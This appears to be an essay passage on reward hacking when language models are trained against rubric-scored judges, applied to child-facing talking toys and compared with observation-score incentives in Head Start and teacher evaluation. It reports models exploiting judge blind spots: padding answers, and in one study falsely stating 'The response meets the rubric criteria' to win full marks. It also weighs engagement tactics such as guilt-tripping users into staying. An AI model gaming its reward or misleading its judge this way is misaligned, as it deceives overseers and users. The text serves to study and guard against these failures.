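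In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the criteria. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). After every 25 training steps, they had a panel of three stronger models check whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

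With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Models two and four times the size behaved the same way in medicine. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

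Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of criteria for the model's medical answers and had wrongly credited only about 10 per cent. But training reinforces any change that earns credit, even mistaken credit, so the mistakes make up a growing share of what the model learns. Agreement between software and human coders on ordinary recordings may be just as poor a guide to how the software would perform as a reward.

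The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, and all three could easily occur in interaction coding. The judge gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, which would be like giving a toy full credit for naming a child's feeling when it hadn't helped her with it. It credited content that was only implied, which would be like counting "Let's work it out together" as a hint. It also accepted answers that were only roughly on topic, which would be like counting any remark about cows as a response to the girl's idea that cows can't see their own tails.

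Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model's answers before and after training under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it had the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

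The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 per cent to correctness and things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. Another limitation is that the panel consisted of language models, although it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

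### Better coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists, then scored it on coverage, using detailed criteria like those it had trained on, and on appropriateness, using physician-written criteria kept out of training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

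The researchers saw the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Because the reward is a sum, a few easy points can make up for a serious omission.

The results differed by domain. The last two columns below show how often each of two language models, judging blind and without any criteria, preferred the untrained model's answer.

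| Domain | Change in appropriateness | First judge preferred untrained | Second judge preferred untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

Only writing improved on both kinds of test, and the researchers don't know why. In dialogue, the task closest to what a talking toy does, both judges preferred the trained model on average, but its appropriateness fell. A developer who relied on overall preference would have released that model. Early users of the GPT-4o update similarly liked a version that was worse for them.

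### Answers that claim to comply

In October, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported a cruder failure. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one model to imitate complete answers from a teacher model that had access to the criteria and instructions to maximize the score. By step 600 of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the model's answers to science questions. One answer included a statement that it contained a full derivation and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, although the passage quoted in the paper describes a derivation without supplying one.

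The researchers then told the same judge not to give credit for such claims and had it regrade the flagged answers. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model had first learned to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on its own drafts. The search flagged only 1.7 per cent of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. So the same reward and judge can produce very different amounts of cheating, depending on what the model learned beforehand.

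A toy could similarly learn to say "I can hear that you're sad, and I'm going to follow your lead," which nearly repeats a coding manual's description of sensitivity. A judge reading the transcript might rate the toy as sensitive even if it then changed the subject.

### When funding or jobs depend on the score

People have worked under observation scores for years, sometimes with funding at stake. The largest example is Head Start, the US government's preschool programme for low-income families. *Evaluating the Head Start Designation Renewal System* describes how CLASS became part of its funding rules in 2011. A local programme with low scores must compete to keep its grant. The thresholds in the Office of Head Start's *Designation Renewal System Overview* are 5 for emotional support, 5 for classroom organization and 2.3 for instructional support. The instructional support threshold was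 due to rise to 2.5, but the Office of Head Start's *Head Start Program CLASS Implementation Date Delay* postpones the increase until August 2027.

Scores did rise at first. *Tracking Quality in Head Start Classrooms* (2016), a report by ACF, the federal agency that runs Head Start, compared classroom surveys from 2006, 2009 and 2014 and found some overall improvement. The average score for instructional support rose from 1.9 in 2006 to 2.4 in 2014, according to a news article reposted by Child Care Canada. Scores on a second observation tool also rose over this period, which makes it less likely that teachers had merely learned to perform for CLASS. However, the period began five years before the new funding rules, so the rules can't explain all of the rise.

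*HHS' Historical Approach to Head Start Regulation Following the 2007 Statutory Reauthorization* (Schreier, Rendon and Benton, 2026) reports that average scores in all three domains were practically flat from the 2015 to the 2026 financial year. Between 2015 and 2024, spending per preschool place rose 49 per cent more than inflation. The brief comes from the health department and argues that the department's earlier regulations failed. The flat scores are also a problem for a simple version of Goodhart's law, which would predict a rise. Perhaps most programmes were already safely above the thresholds and had little reason to improve their scores, or perhaps interactions with children are hard to fake in front of an observer. The brief doesn't compare the scores with children's progress over those years.

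Louisiana put even more weight on CLASS by making it the only basis for rating publicly funded programmes. Brookings' *The value of systemwide, high-quality data in early childhood education* reports that the average score rose from 4.70 to 5.13 in three years, and the share of programmes rated proficient rose from 62 to 85 per cent. The state also sent outside observers to half of all classrooms each year to check the scores. The improvement may be real, since weak programmes got help and teachers got training, but the article doesn't report whether children learned more. Brookings' *Accountability for early education* describes research by Bassok, Dee and Latham on incentives in other rating systems. The research found some improvement in programmes but did not examine long-run effects on children.

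Evidence from schools shows more clearly how high stakes can distort ratings. Grissom and Loeb (2017), in *Assessing Principals' Assessments*, asked 98 head teachers in Miami to rate a few of their teachers in confidence, then compared these ratings with the official ones the same heads gave that year. Fewer than 3 per cent of the district's teachers got an official rating below "effective" on any standard. Even teachers whom heads had privately called "very ineffective" in the classroom got official ratings averaging above 3, the score for "effective". The heads had evidently seen the weaknesses but were reluctant to record them.

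Both sets of ratings nevertheless had similar correlations with how much teachers raised pupils' test scores. The stakes had inflated the ratings, but the ranking of teachers was still informative. An inflated score may therefore still help a developer compare two toys, even if it is useless for deciding whether either one passes. But in this case the raters, who had to face the teachers afterwards, inflated the ratings. Training changes the behaviour that raters see, which can make the ranking uninformative too.

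Teacher evaluation reforms of this kind, which often combined classroom observations with test results, didn't help pupils on average. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023) compared US states that adopted the reforms at different times and ruled out an average gain in achievement of 0.015 standard deviations or more. According to The Hechinger Report, though, the reforms worked very well in about six states, while pupils' performance fell in about six others.

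None of these examples clearly shows observation scores rising while children's results stayed flat. In the preschool examples, scores rose, but the reports don't link the rise to children's learning. In schools, pupils' results stayed flat on average, but the study didn't isolate the effect of observation scores. The evidence is consistent with attaching stakes to the scores being harmless, useless or, in a few states, damaging.

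### Whether engagement is easier to exploit

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make failures of metrics worse. Engagement metrics do have one advantage over coded scores, since claims alone can't raise them. Wang and colleagues' model earned full marks by stating that it had met the criteria, but a return visit is recorded only if the user comes back.

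A system may be able to raise a coded score just by misleading the judge, whereas to raise engagement it has to change what users do, perhaps by flattering them or making them feel guilty for leaving. A system that misleads the judge with empty talk about feelings wastes a child's time, but it is probably less harmful than a companion that has learned to keep a lonely teenager from logging off. The difference is smaller if the manual scores the user's behaviour, because a system can then raise the score by changing how the user behaves.

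Coded scores also face more optimization pressure than engagement metrics. Measuring retention requires real users, and thirty-day retention takes thirty days to measure. A software judge can score replies to simulated children around the clock, so training can exploit the judge's blind spots before any child has used the product. Developers can also optimize for engagement faster by training a model to predict it, as the Chai team did, and that model will have blind spots too. But a live test will soon show whether users stay longer, while no equally easy test shows whether a reply was sensitive.

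On the other hand, people can check a coded score. A coder who rereads the transcript can see that the toy never answered the child, and regrading exposed the false claims in the October study. Nobody can find such an error in a count of return visits, because the count is correct. Coded scores judged by software are probably easier to exploit than engagement, but the exploitation is easier to discover and may do less harm.

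### Possible remedies

Held-out codes are scores that a developer uses for evaluation but never for training. In the September study, the physicians' criteria measured different things from the coverage score, so they revealed a decline that it had missed. A second judge applying the original criteria would have caught some false credits but not the buried advice. A developer who trains a toy on quality of feedback could hold out intrusiveness and the child's opportunities to speak, and score both over whole conversations. But if the team picks each new version by its held-out scores, those scores gradually become targets too, so it should save some codes for occasional use.

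In a blind human audit, the coders shouldn't see the software's scores either, and they should be independent of the people who want a good result. Grissom and Loeb cite a Chicago study in which head teachers gave the highest rating much more often than outside observers of the same lesson did. Blatant exploitation is easy to find. If 65 per cent of new credits are wrong, a coder who checks ten of them will almost certainly find an error. Finding rare faults still requires deliberate tests of difficult situations. Coders should check the highest-scoring conversations as well as a random sample, because optimization concentrates the judge's errors there.

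Negative criteria address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Developmental manuals already provide material for such criteria, since Ainsworth's scales describe a mother who scores 1 as carefully as one who scores 9. But if faults only subtract points, a system can earn those points back elsewhere. The September study therefore grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. It also added failure clauses, which cancel a group's credit if the answer makes a particular serious mistake. The table compares these changes with others that the researchers tried.

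| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
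| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Limiting length and changing the weights barely helped. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, and the failure clauses added perhaps two more points, which could be due to chance. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as the more elaborate method. This gives some support for rating each reply as a whole, although such a rating is hard to fit into a sum. None of these methods restored appropriateness to its level before training.

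Limits on optimization stop a model from moving far enough to find the worst exploits. The usual limit is the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

adjusted reward = reward − β × distance from the starting model

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved. In the September study, a strong penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning much. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried a more selective penalty. They found that replies that exploited the reward tended to be outliers in the reward model's internal representation, far from the starting model's usual replies. Penalizing outliers reduced exploitation while leaving the model freer to change in other ways. An unusually helpful reply from a toy might also be an outlier,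 so a developer would want people to read some of the replies that the penalty suppresses.

Stopping training early is simpler, if the developer knows when to stop. On a separate medical benchmark, Mahmoud and colleagues' model, trained with the weak judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge's own scores did not show the decline. The researchers found a warning sign by measuring how likely the model was, when it couldn't see the criteria, to give the kind of answers it gave when it could. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. That may still be too slow, since appropriateness in the September study fell by 20 points in the first 50 steps.

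Periodic checks against outcomes are the only remedy that tests the goal itself. A developer could measure children's language every year and see whether higher-scoring conversations still go with better results. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.25 to 0.10, the developer would need about 650 children before the change and 650 after it. But a stable correlation doesn't show that a higher average score means better conversations. The Miami ratings kept their correlation while their level became meaningless. A toy's average score could also rise by a point without any benefit to children, even if better conversations still scored higher. Only a randomized trial comparing the old and new versions would detect this.
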